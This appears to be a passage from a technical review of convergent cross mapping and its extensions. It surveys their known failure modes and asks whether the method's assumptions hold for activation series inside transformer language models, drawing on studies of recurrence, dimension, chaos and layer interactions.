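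With perfect data, all three correlations equal 1, and the partial cross mapping formula becomes zero divided by zero. This fits the proof by Cummins and colleagues that reconstruction cannot separate direct links from indirect ones in a purely deterministic system. Partial cross mapping can separate them only when the data are imperfect enough that a direct link makes the direct estimate noticeably better than the indirect one.

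It often succeeds under those conditions. On 1,000-step stretches of simulated data from three species, it rejected indirect links in a chain and a loop that ordinary cross mapping had reported as direct. Leng and colleagues also tested it on five simulated networks of 20 genes, with ten runs of 21 time points per gene. The average area under the ROC curve was about 0.75, so a randomly chosen real link scored higher than a randomly chosen absent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

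With a cutoff of about 0.1 instead of 0.5, the method found the two feeding links in a food chain of three plankton species and rejected the indirect link from the bottom of the chain to the top. The right cutoff evidently varies between systems, so it is hard to choose one without already knowing some of the links.

*MXMap* (Zhang, Mirallès and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several intermediate variables at once. It first runs CCM on every pair and draws an arrow in the direction with the higher skill. For each arrow that might be indirect, it combines the delay vectors of all the intermediate variables and calculates $\varrho_D$. It removes the arrow if $\varrho_D$ is too small a fraction of the ordinary skill.

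The MXMap paper compared MXMap with other methods on simulated species, counting the arrows each method missed, added or reversed. One of these methods, PCMCI, is the predecessor of PCMCI+, the method from the ozone study.

| System | MXMap, without / with noise | PCMCI, without / with noise | Granger, without / with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 species, with a loop | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| 5 species, no loop | 1 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
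| 5 species, with a loop | 0 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 12 / 12 |
| 6 species, no loop | 2 / 4 | 11 / 3 | 11 / 12 |
| 7 species, with a loop | 4 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 15 / 15 |

MXMap made the fewest errors in most of these cases, but PCMCI did slightly better on the noisy six-species system. Every real link in the simulations had the same strength, 0.35, so the results do not show how well one cutoff works when links vary in strength. Zhang and colleagues set the cutoff by hand, at 0.45 in one experiment and 0.6 in another.

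Another test of MXMap used winter weather around Montreal, where cloud water affects radiation and radiation affects temperature near the ground. MXMap found both links but added a third arrow. With one arrow per pair of variables, the extra arrow must connect cloud water and temperature, the indirect link that conditioning was supposed to remove.

Both methods can account only for recorded variables. Leng and colleagues found links among air pollutants in Hong Kong, but they lacked complete data on temperature, humidity and wind, and they acknowledge that common causes might explain some of the links. They also say their method does not cover strongly coupled, synchronised variables. MXMap's first stage is especially vulnerable to synchrony because it chooses a direction based on which cross mapping has the higher skill. In short recordings of the two-species model at a coupling of 0.2,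 this rule would have picked the wrong direction.

Partial cross mapping also uses a different idea of causation from the one needed for interpretability. Leng and colleagues interpret a direct cause as a term in the system's equations, and distinguish this from the statistical definition based on interventions.

### Comparing velocities instead of values

Cross-map skill can be high even when the estimates are crude. If a driver's values fall into two well-separated clusters, estimates that only identify the right cluster will correlate strongly with the true values. *Tangent Space Causal Inference*, by Butler, Waxman and Djurić, replaces this correlation with a stricter comparison of how the two reconstructed states move.

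Let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ be the delay vectors of X and Y, moving with velocities $u(\tilde x)$ and $v(\tilde y)$. If X drives Y, there should be a smooth map $F$ with $\tilde x = F(\tilde y)$. By the chain rule, the same map determines how the velocities correspond:

$$u(\tilde x) = J_F(\tilde y)\,v(\tilde y)$$

Here $J_F$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of $\tilde x$ for a small change in each coordinate of $\tilde y$. The test statistic is the average cosine of the angle between the real and predicted velocities:

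$$r_{X\to Y} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u(F(\tilde y))^\top J_F(\tilde y)\,v(\tilde y)}{\lVert u(F(\tilde y))\rVert\;\lVert J_F(\tilde y)\,v(\tilde y)\rVert}\right]$$

For example, if the real velocity is (3, 4) and the prediction is (4, 3), the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. If the prediction is (4, −3), it is at right angles to the real velocity and the cosine is 0. The simplest version of the method estimates velocities from differences between successive values and fits the Jacobian to the nearest neighbours of each delay vector.

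Butler, Waxman and Djurić tested the method on a Rössler system that drives a Lorenz system. At a coupling strength of 1, the cosines clustered near 1 in the true direction and around 0 in the false one. Over 100 trials, the method separated the two directions more clearly than CCM did across a range of coupling strengths. Granger's test wrongly indicated two-way influence at every non-zero strength they tried.

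They also simulated three double pendulums, one of which drove the other two, with irregular and incomplete observations:

| Link | CCM | CCM with a neural network | Tangent-space method with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z to X (real) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Z to Y (real) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Highest of the four absent links | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

For the link from Z to Y, most of the improvement came from using a neural network to learn the map. Comparing velocities added only 0.03 for that link but made a much larger difference for the other one.

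Added random noise degraded both methods at a similar rate. The tangent-space scores started further apart, so they still indicated the right direction at noise levels where CCM's did not. The tangent-space method was also less likely to report a strong false link when a sine wave contaminated the series.

The method still fails under synchrony, because its statistic equals 1 whenever an exact smooth map exists, and smooth synchrony creates such a map in both directions. The Rössler and Lorenz systems approach that state at a coupling of about 3. *Tangent Space Causal Inference* reports that the method resists synchrony better than CCM does, but acknowledges that synchrony becomes inevitable as the coupling grows. The method also assumes that differential equations govern the system, whereas token generation jumps from one state to the next and has no velocity between steps.

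### Similar periods and symmetric systems

Park, Ha and Kim (2023), in *A general model-based causal inference method overcomes the curse of synchrony*, avoid state reconstruction altogether. They check whether the data fit an equation of the form

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N)$$

where $f$ always increases or always decreases with each cause. If X is the only cause and increases Y's growth, Y must grow faster whenever X is higher. The test takes every pair of times $t$ and $t^*$ at which $X(t) > X(t^*)$ and calculates

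$$I(t,t^*) = \big[X(t)-X(t^*)\big]\,\big[\dot Y(t)-\dot Y(t^*)\big]$$

where $\dot Y$ is Y's rate of change. The score is 1 if this product is always positive. To test whether X suppresses Y, they reverse the sign. With several causes, they compare only times at which every cause differs in the direction that should increase Y's growth.

A single recording can still suggest the wrong cause. If $X = \cos t$ and $Y = \sin t$, then $\dot Y = X$ and $\dot X = -Y$, so X seems to increase Y's growth and Y seems to suppress X. Both hypotheses get a perfect score, whichever is true. Park and colleagues therefore use many recordings with different starting states. They also add a surrogate test to reject indirect causes.

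To test the method on unrelated series with similar rhythms, they combined Veilleux's predator and prey data with a recording of a synthetic genetic oscillator, chosen for its similar phase. Their method and partial cross mapping both found two separate feedback loops, while CCM and Granger's test added false links between the microbes and the genes. When they halved the sampling rate, partial cross mapping became much less accurate, but their method still found the correct network.

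Park and colleagues use "generalized synchrony" to mean that components have similar periods, which is a weaker condition than one state being a function of the other. They say their method cannot handle completely synchronised systems. It also cannot handle an influence that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It may classify an indirect influence as direct if the intermediate step is fast. In one bacterial network, it inferred direct links between proteins, although those links run through messenger RNA.

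Symmetry causes the opposite error, a missed link. In the Lorenz system, X cannot be fully recovered from Z's record even though X affects Z. Duan and colleagues split X's delay vectors into two groups with k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They then put each of Z's delay vectors in the same group as the X vector from the same time, run CCM within each group and average the results. This raised the skill of estimating X from Z, from 0.471 to 0.992.

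The same procedure raised the skill on twelve other three-dimensional systems to at least 0.87, from starting values that ranged from 0.01 to 0.58. Influence runs both ways in all of these systems, so the tests show that splitting can recover missed links but not how often it adds false ones. The method also performed poorly on a system with four-fold symmetry, where ordinary CCM already gave the right answer.

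### Pooling short runs

CCM usually needs at least 30 successive observations, but many ecological records have fewer than ten. Ecologists often have short records from many places, though, and *Spatial convergent cross mapping to detect causal relationships from short time series* (Clark, Ye and colleagues, 2015) combines them into one library. The analyst builds each delay vector from a single record, then searches for neighbours among the vectors from all the records.

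Pooling 20 records of eight years each gives 120 delay vectors when $E = 3$, but only 20 when $E = 8$. Pooling can supply closer neighbours, but it cannot reconstruct a state that needs a longer history than any single record contains, because each delay vector must come from one record. *Farmland practices are driving bird population decline across Europe* applies pooling to 170 bird species in 28 countries, using data from 2007 to 2016. Each country contributes at most ten yearly values per species, too few for ordinary CCM.

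Pooling assumes that all the runs follow the same rules. If they don't, similar delay vectors from different runs can correspond to different states of the driver. Constant differences between runs can also create false links. Suppose X and Y both stay near 10 in one run and near 20 in another. Y's delay vector then identifies the run, and the run gives X's approximate value, even if neither series affects the other. Subtracting each run's average removes this error, but it doesn't help if the runs differ in how they change over time.

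For a language model, the runs would be separate answers, and different prompts may produce quite different dynamics.

### What each repair leaves unsolved

Of these repairs, only the lag test can show which of two fully synchronised processes drives the other, and it works only when there is a detectable delay.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Extra data needed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
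| Cross-map lags | Strong one-way driving that looks two-way | Sampling fast enough to show the delay | Cycles, long delay vectors and shared drivers with unequal delays |
| Surrogate series | Coincidental skill | None for artificial surrogates; many runs for swapped ones | Cannot show direction; a poor choice creates false positives |
| Partial cross mapping and MXMap | Indirect links | Good records of every intermediate variable | Synchrony, noisy or missing intermediates, and hand-set cutoffs |
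| Tangent-space inference | High skill from crude estimates | Samples close enough in time to estimate velocities | Synchrony and systems that change in jumps |
| Test for a consistently positive or negative effect | Similar periods and indirect links | Many runs with dense sampling | Complete synchrony and influences that change sign |
| Splitting a symmetric system | Missed links | None | Symmetry of more than two-fold order; unknown false positive rate |
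| Pooling short runs | Too few delay vectors | Many runs of the same system | Differences between runs and a limit on $E$ |

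## Measurements of whether a generating model meets the method's assumptions

Cross mapping requires a system that repeatedly returns near its earlier states, moves in few enough dimensions for those returns to be close, and follows a fixed, smooth rule. A single series must also carry enough information to identify the state. Researchers have measured several of these properties in language models, usually for other purposes. The models they studied have between 14 million and 34 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems. Nearly all the measurements use whole vectors instead of the single-number series that cross mapping needs.

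### Returning to earlier states

A generating model's full state is its context, which grows with each token, so only part of that state can recur, such as the last few tokens or the vectors the model computes from them.

Farid looked for such returns in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 continued prompts for 576 tokens, and Farid compared its final hidden state (the vector from which it computes next-token scores) across pairs of generation steps. The closest 5% of pairs counted as recurrences. Some recurrences are guaranteed under this definition, so the useful measure is the share that belong to runs, where two stretches of text stay close over successive steps. Two delay vectors are close only when their series stay close in this way. Across ten prompts, the median share was 0.67 at temperature 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. GPT-2 writes coherent text mainly at temperatures around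 0.8, near which about two-thirds of the close pairs were isolated coincidences.

The high share at low temperature comes from repetition loops. When Farid decoded greedily for 320 tokens from 40 prompts, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each ended in a loop for 37 of them. The loops had a median period of 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia-160M. With sampling, 68% of GPT-2's texts and 74% of Pythia's ended in a loop at temperature 0.3, but at most 6% did at 0.7 and none did at 0.9 or above.

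Loops provide many close neighbours, but they make cross mapping useless. Once a loop has settled, every activation series repeats with the same period, so almost any series can be estimated from any other, even if neither drives the other.

Some reasoning models return to earlier states without looping exactly. Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B on 18 school maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At temperature 0.2, it kept returning to the same step with slightly different wording, and 13 of the 18 attempts reached the limit. Such returns could provide neighbours without making every series periodic. But Farid did not measure how close the model came to its earlier states, and the returns occurred when it was failing at its task.

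Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, plotted the recurrences of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The plot for the first layer showed mostly scattered points, as in random noise. The plot for the last layer showed many short runs and blocks in which the hidden state stayed in one region before moving abruptly to another, often when the topic changed. Within such a block, many of a moment's close neighbours come from the same passage. They are of little use for cross mapping, which needs the state to return to the same region at well-separated times.

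### How many dimensions the activity fills

The correlation dimension measures how quickly close pairs of points become rare as the definition of "close" gets stricter. If $S(\varepsilon)$ is the fraction of pairs less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the dimension is the number $d$ for which

$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^d$$

at small distances. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the number of close pairs on a line, and divides it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

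In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) applied this measure to the list of log-probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token. They replayed up to 20,000 tokens from each of 60 long articles in an encyclopedia of philosophy through a range of models. For well-trained models, the average dimension settled near 6.5, though individual articles ranged from 3.3 to 8.3 in Qwen2.5-32B. Computer code gave about 5, and shuffled text typically gave more than 10.

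In a test of free generation, eight models received 512 tokens of randomly chosen names and continued the list for another 512. The dimension ranged from 3.5 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 8.9 for Yi1.5-34B and InternLM2.5-20B. It correlated strongly with the models' scores on a benchmark of long text completion (rank correlation 0.95). If this holds more widely, better models will be harder to analyse by cross mapping.

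The next table shows what these dimensions would imply for an analyst who starts with one 500-token answer. The number of lags comes from Takens' condition $E > 2d$, and the amount of data comes from the rule that halving the distance between neighbours takes about $2^d$ times as many points.

| States measured | Dimension $d$ | Smallest $E$ | Data needed to halve the distance | Steps, starting from 500 |
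|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short patterns repeated exactly | 1.8 | 4 | 3.5 times | 1,700 |
| Computer code | 5 | 11 | 32 times | 16,000 |
| Philosophy articles | 6.5 | 14 | 91 times | 45,000 |
| Highest value in free generation | 8.9 | 18 | 480 times | 240,000 |
| For comparison | 10 | 21 | 1,024 times | 512,000 |

At a dimension of 6.5, the analyst could halve the distance by pooling about 90 answers, which is easy for anyone who can run the model. Halving it again would take about 4.1 million steps. Pooling also assumes that all the answers follow the same dynamics.

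The estimates rely on a narrow range of distances. For an article of 20,000 tokens, Du and Tanaka-Ishii's default settings use distances within which 10 to about 10,000 pairs of points lie. At $d = 6.5$, this thousandfold increase in pairs takes less than a threefold increase in distance. The correlation dimension can also be lower than the dimension in Takens' theorem, so the values of $E$ in the table may be too small. A low dimension also doesn't show that the system is deterministic, since Du and Tanaka-Ishii report a dimension below 2 for the Pólya urn, a random process in which each draw makes the same outcome more likely next time.

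### Differences between layers

Zhang and colleagues, whose notation for the residual stream appeared earlier, estimated the dimension of each layer in Qwen3-8B-Base. They used the distances from each hidden state to its nearest neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \Big\langle \ln r_{20}(i) - \ln r_j(i) \Big\rangle$$

Here $r_j(i)$ is the distance from state $i$ to its $j$th nearest neighbour, and the angle brackets denote the average over all states and over each state's 19 nearest neighbours. In one dimension, the 20th neighbour is typically about twice as far away as the 10th. In ten dimensions, it is only about 7% farther, because most of the volume of a ten-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

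The estimated dimension dropped in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, although it was less distinct in Gemma. This suggests that the method would need less data from the middle layers than from the layers around them.

However, the result is too limited to set $E$. The states came from greedy answers to 50 maths questions, with at most 30 tokens from each, so each layer had at most 1,500 states. These states reflect differences between questions as well as changes within an answer. The analysis used 20 neighbours per state, and each state had at most 29 others from the same answer, so many of the neighbours may also have come from nearby tokens.

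Jaca and colleagues compared the first and last layers of their reasoning model. The first layer resembled a set of random vectors, apart from repeated tokens, while the last layer had the scaling expected of a lower-dimensional structure. The estimated dimension depended on how they measured distance, so they treated it as a sign of structure rather than a precise value.

### Whether one series can represent the state

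Du and Tanaka-Ishii also tested delay embedding directly. They joined three or five successive log-probability vectors into a single vector and measured the dimension again. The slope that gives the dimension barely changed at small distances but became steeper at larger ones, which they attribute to accumulated noise. They conclude that one log-probability vector is enough to estimate the dimension, and warn that delay embedding is sensitive to noise and rarely gives satisfactory results outside simple, low-dimensional systems.

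This does not show that one vector identifies the model's state, because the dimension could stay the same when lags are added even if the lags separate states that produce the same vector. For example, a loop of string that crosses itself on a table is still one-dimensional, even though the crossing point corresponds to two places on the string. In general, a projection can preserve the dimension of a $d$-dimensional set with only $d$ coordinates, but it needs more than $2d$ to avoid crossings.

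Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and corresponded poorly to differences in meaning. Comparing windows of successive states, often 16 tokens long, gave smoother results. They conclude that the model's state is spread over the context and that a language model resembles a delay system, whose next step depends on a stretch of its past. This supports using lags in principle, but each of their hidden states contains 1,536 numbers, while an activation series has one number per step.

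None of these studies tests whether the rest of the model's activity can be reconstructed from the recent values of a single head or feature. An analyst could test this by building delay vectors from one series, using them to estimate many other activations, and checking the estimates on answers left out of the library. If the estimates were poor, a negative cross-mapping result would be hard to interpret, though good estimates would still not show which process drives which.

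### Greedy decoding, sampling and chaos

Even under greedy decoding, as Jaca and colleagues note, rounding errors and the way a graphics processor groups its work can change the output.

In small models, greedy decoding usually leads to the periodic loops described above. Farid found that these loops were harder to break in larger Pythia models. The temperature at which a typical loop had an even chance of lasting 16 more cycles rose from 0.43 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.64 in the 1-billion-parameter model. An analyst who turns off sampling to satisfy Takens' theorem may therefore get a series that cross mapping cannot use.

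Jaca and colleagues used greedy decoding to test for chaos, in which tiny differences between two states grow exponentially. They made a very small random change to the prompt's numerical form and compared the resulting answer with the original. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually the accumulated difference changed one token, and the runs separated abruptly.

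They call this a hallmark of chaos, but they could not reliably measure the Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate usually used to define chaos. The distances they measured changed in jumps, so exponential curves fitted them poorly. Farid also lists the exponent for text generation as unmeasured. The experiment shows that greedy generation is sensitive to small changes, but not that it has smooth chaotic dynamics like those of the Lorenz system.

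A further test limited how far back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never separated, because the altered prompt dropped out of reach while the runs were still producing identical tokens. With long windows, they separated, but only after a delay. This confirms that attention carries the difference forward. It also suggests that limiting attention could make recurrence possible, because the state no longer has to grow if only a bounded stretch of recent text can affect what follows.

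People normally run reasoning models with sampling, which removes determinism. Farid cites the developers' recommended temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.6 for Qwen3. When Jaca and colleagues sampled at 0.6, the scaling they had found in the last layer no longer held, while the first layer hardly changed.

That result is hard to reconcile with the steady scaling that Du and Tanaka-Ishii found on human-written articles, since a model cannot fully predict human text either. Text length may explain part of the difference. Du and Tanaka-Ishii used up to 20,000 tokens per article, while Jaca and colleagues had a context limit of 3,096 tokens.

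On replay, the text determines every activation exactly, but no simple deterministic rule produces the text. Qwen2.5-32B had an average perplexity of 6.7 on the philosophy articles, so its uncertainty about each token was roughly that of a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens. Each token therefore added about $\log_2 6.7 \approx 2.7$ bits of information that the model had not predicted. Fourteen tokens, enough for one delay vector at $d = 6.5$, added about 38 bits, equivalent to a choice among more than 200 billion equally likely sequences.

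As with other randomly driven systems, similar delay vectors may represent different states when different text produced them. But many sequences would have similar effects, so the number of possible sequences exaggerates the difficulty.

### Slow series and changing rules

Some activation series change much more slowly than the words. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a layer's activations are at two positions $\tau$ tokens apart:

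$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_T\right]$$

Here $\phi^{(\ell)}_T$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$ at position $T$, normalized to have a mean of zero and an average squared length of one. This autocorrelation is 1 at $\tau = 0$ and falls towards zero as the activations at the two positions become unrelated. In Gemma 2 9B, run on The Pile, a large collection of texts, it fell more slowly in deeper layers.

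The cause of the autocorrelation was traced in a small transformer trained on an artificial language in which one hidden symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on for five levels, until there are 32 tokens. Symbols near the top govern long stretches of the sequence. Deeper layers encoded these higher symbols, and the code often persisted until the stretch ended. In the fourth layer, these persistent codes accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation.

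The hidden causes of real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse-autoencoder features as substitutes. Layers whose features stayed active for longer had higher autocorrelation, and removing the persistent features reduced it. A series cannot influence its own later values on replay, so this persistence must come from the text and the layers below, and is not evidence that the deeper layer has dynamics of its own.

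Cross mapping can easily give misleading results when series change slowly. It tends to match each moment to the ones just before and after it, when any other slow series has also barely changed.

Leaving out delay vectors that share values with the current one does not solve this. Suppose each series consists of 0.99 times its previous value plus new random noise. With $E = 14$ and a lag of one step, the nearest permitted moments are 14 steps away on either side. If the algorithm picks those two and averages them, the expected correlation between the estimates and the true values is

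$$\frac{0.99^{14}}{\sqrt{(1 + 0.99^{28})/2}} \approx 0.93$$

For a series that keeps 0.95 of its value at each step, the figure is 0.62. The skill can even appear to converge as the library grows, because a larger randomly chosen library is more likely to contain moments close to the current one.

An analyst could exclude a wider band of times, such as everything within 100 steps. This would remove almost all of the error for the series with 0.95, but still allow a correlation of about 0.49 for the series with 0.99. Taking neighbours only from other answers would be safer, but either choice leaves only distant recurrences, which are scarce when the dimension is high.

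The rule linking recent activity to the next step may also change as the context grows. The clearest evidence comes from repetition loops. For each cycle of a loop, Farid measured the smallest gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of the highest-scoring alternative. In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth, even though the repeated words were the same. Most gaps levelled off after a few cycles.

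Context length also affects the dimension. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii limited how much preceding text a model could use, the dimension rose from about 3 with very short contexts to 8 at 32 tokens, then fell towards 6.5. The early part of an answer may therefore behave differently from the rest. None of these studies measures how much the dynamics drift within an ordinary answer. This drift matters because slow drift made false links common in Cobey and Baskerville's epidemic simulations.

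### Smooth layers and discrete tokens

A transformer responds smoothly to small changes within one generation step. Jaca and colleagues altered the input by different amounts and measured the effect in the middle layers. The effect grew in proportion to the alteration, with a fitted exponent of $0.993 \pm 0.007$, where 1 means exact proportionality. For very small alterations, 16-bit rounding error hid the relationship.

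The change from one state to the next is not smooth when the program picks a token. Suppose two nearly identical states give the same two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, but in opposite order. Greedy decoding then picks different tokens, and the next states can be far apart, which violates the requirement that nearby states have nearby successors. Sampling makes the probability of choosing each token change smoothly with the state, but the choice itself is still discrete.

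Tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many possible contexts of any given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. The measured values of 5 or 6.5 therefore describe how the points spread out at the distances the data can resolve, not the dimension of a smooth attractor.

A researcher can remove the jumps by changing how the model generates. Farid describes work by Jones in which the program doesn't pick a next token, but feeds back the average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting system is continuous, and Jones found periodic orbits and chaos in it. It would suit delay embedding much better, but a link found in this system might not exist when the same model writes ordinary text.

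Jaca and colleagues also obtained smoother trajectories by converting each generated sentence into a single vector. For cross mapping, this averaging would hide any lag shorter than a sentence.

### Transformers that embed their input

Farid notes that neural networks can forecast chaotic physical systems from past data. A transformer could do this by performing delay embedding itself. Suppose a researcher trains a transformer to predict the X coordinate of the Lorenz system, with one measurement per token. Attention can gather the current and earlier values into one vector. If the researcher can then read the unseen Y and Z coordinates from the activations, the transformer has reconstructed the system's state.

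Reconstructing the Lorenz system would show what the transformer computes about its input. When cross mapping is applied to a language model, however, the unseen state is the model's own and the activations are the measurements. A transformer could reconstruct the Lorenz system perfectly even if the output of one attention head contained little information about the rest of the network. The Lorenz system is also smooth and deterministic, with an attractor of just over two dimensions, and no equations of this kind are known for text.

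### Verdict on each assumption

The verdicts depend on how the model runs. "Unmeasured" means that none of the studies above tested the assumption.

| Assumption | Replay | Greedy generation | Sampled generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state returns | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Recent activity returns at well-separated times | Partly met, but deeper layers change slowly | Met in loops, where it doesn't help; partly met elsewhere | Partly met, with mostly brief returns |
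| The activity fills few dimensions | Partly met: about 6.5 for prose | Partly met: structure in the last layer, but no reliable value | Partly met, with conflicting evidence |
| The present state determines the next | Partly met: the text fixes the activations, but not its own next token | Met, apart from rounding | Violated |
| The rule stays the same over time | Unmeasured within ordinary text | Violated in the first cycles of a loop; otherwise unmeasured | Unmeasured |
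| Nearby states have nearby successors | Partly met: only when the next tokens match | Violated where a small change alters the token | Violated |
| One activation series identifies the state | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

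## Whether the false positives carry over to transformer internals

No published study appears to have measured how often cross mapping finds false links between activation series. For now, the argument that its known failures carry over to transformers is based on their architecture. Its four premises are that every series depends on the same text, that the same quantity appears in many places, that time lags often fail to show direction, and that replaying a text gives the same series as generating it. Measurements made for other purposes support some of these premises better than others.

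### One text behind every series

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Any two activation series from the same run therefore share the input tokens as a driver, even if neither series affects the other.

The relationship between a transformer's internal state and its input text resembles generalised synchrony. In the auxiliary-system test, two copies of a transformer that receive the same text immediately have the same internal state, because the text completely determines that state.

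But that makes the test too easy. A fairer version would give the copies different prompts of the same length, followed by the same long passage. The copies would then hold different keys and values for their prompts, and a head that kept attending to the prompt might never match its counterpart. The architecture guarantees synchrony with the whole text but not with the last few tokens, and the short delay vectors used in cross mapping cover only a few tokens.

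A shared driver lets an analyst estimate one series from another only if the series used for the estimate contains enough information about the driver. In principle, a series of whole vectors does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector at the last token. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is zero either for all weights or only for a set of weights with probability zero. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors, and showed that ordinary gradient descent does not move a model into the probability-zero set. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

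One such vector therefore identifies the text, and the text determines every other activation up to that token. So a map exists from the vector to each of those activations, including ones that neither influenced it nor were influenced by it. For whole vectors, the existence of a map is not evidence that one drives the other.

But the proof guarantees only that the vectors differ. Cross mapping also needs similar vectors to go with similar values in the other process. If someone gave every sentence a different random number, each number would identify its sentence, but sentences with neighbouring numbers would be no more alike than any others. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers text without relying on neighbouring vectors. It takes all the vectors from one layer and, one position at a time, tries candidate tokens until the model reproduces the vector at that position.

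### The same quantity in many places

The residual stream carries each layer's additions to later layers, so one quantity can appear in many layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features in the stream changed little from layer to layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features between two adjacent layers and compared their automatically written descriptions. The mean similarity of the descriptions was 0.682 for the closest matches and 0.157 for the weakest. Most of the closest matches were features that respond to a single token, such as the name "Cruz".

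If a feature passes unchanged through 20 layers, its 20 series are identical. Each lower reading drives every higher one, giving 190 true links, but cross mapping would also find 190 false links in the opposite direction. When existing text is replayed through the model, an analyst can discard the false links because higher layers can't affect lower ones.

The wiring gives no such protection when a lower and a higher component track the same thing separately. *Progress on Attention*, a set of informal research notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports signs that this kind of overlap is common. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of attention heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. One dictionary for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. In other experiments, they found a group of features tracking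 where the current token is in a sentence or clause.

The following example shows how two such features could produce a false link. Suppose a model replays a price list in which every entry has four tokens. Features P and Q are in the same layer, so neither can influence the other, but both depend on the position within the entry:

| Feature | Item | Colon | Price | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
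| P | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With $E = 2$, P's delay vector at a price is (0.6, 0.4). Its nearest neighbours come from other prices, where Q was 0.5, so the estimate of Q is correct. Q's delay vector, (0.5, 0.3), gives the correct value of P in the same way. Cross mapping therefore indicates influence in both directions.

In a real list, the features would also vary with the wording of each entry. Suppose position accounts for 80% of Q's variance, and wording that has no effect on P accounts for the other 20%. When the library is small, some of the three nearest neighbours come from the wrong position. As it grows, all three come from the right one, and the skill of estimating Q from P approaches

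$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8 + 0.2/3}} \approx 0.86$$

if the neighbours have equal weight. The false link therefore passes the test for convergence. Surrogate series from other answers would expose it only if those answers contained lists with the same rhythm.

Real models also contain groups of components that follow position together. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Three attention heads in layer 18 carry information from the token that names the unit of length, and their total output is largest just before the sentence reaches the target length. Because all three are in the same layer, none can influence another on replay. Cross mapping would probably still link them, since they follow the same countdown.

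However, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer below has just written. The average cosine between the contributions of adjacent layers was about −0.2, so if the two contributions are equally long, the upper layer removes about a fifth of the lower one's. The upper layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces others, so some features may last for only one layer.

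This limits copying but creates another source of error for cross mapping. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. An analyst could therefore estimate either from the other, even though only the earlier layer influences the later one.

### Lags that are zero or keep changing

Influence that travels up the residual stream takes no generation steps, so the lag test has no delay to detect. Ye and colleagues suggest the middle of the delay vector as a rough guide to the best cross-map lag for such an influence. With $E = 14$, that is a lag of −6 or −7, though any value from −13 to 0 would fit. If the two series are near copies, the same range applies in the false direction, so the sign of the lag can't distinguish the true direction from the false one.

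This matters less on replay, because the order of the layers already gives the direction. A greater danger is that a lag can make a false link look real. Suppose one feature responds to the word "not" and another in the same layer responds to whichever word follows "not". The second always becomes active one step after the first, so the lag test could wrongly indicate that the first drives it.

Influence through attention does take time, but the delay depends on the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend while the model processes passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sinks", mainly tokens at the start of the passage and line breaks, where heads direct attention when they have nothing useful to retrieve. The rest was spread over a wide range of distances:

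| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| One token back | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Places set by repetition or structure, such as an earlier use of the same word or the start of a sentence | 11.7% |

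A head can also look back a different distance each time. Oskin identified a group of heads, mostly in layers 15 to 22, that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. If a name appears at tokens 20, 85 and 300, and such a head always attends to the most recent earlier occurrence, it looks back 65 tokens from token 85 and 215 from token 300.

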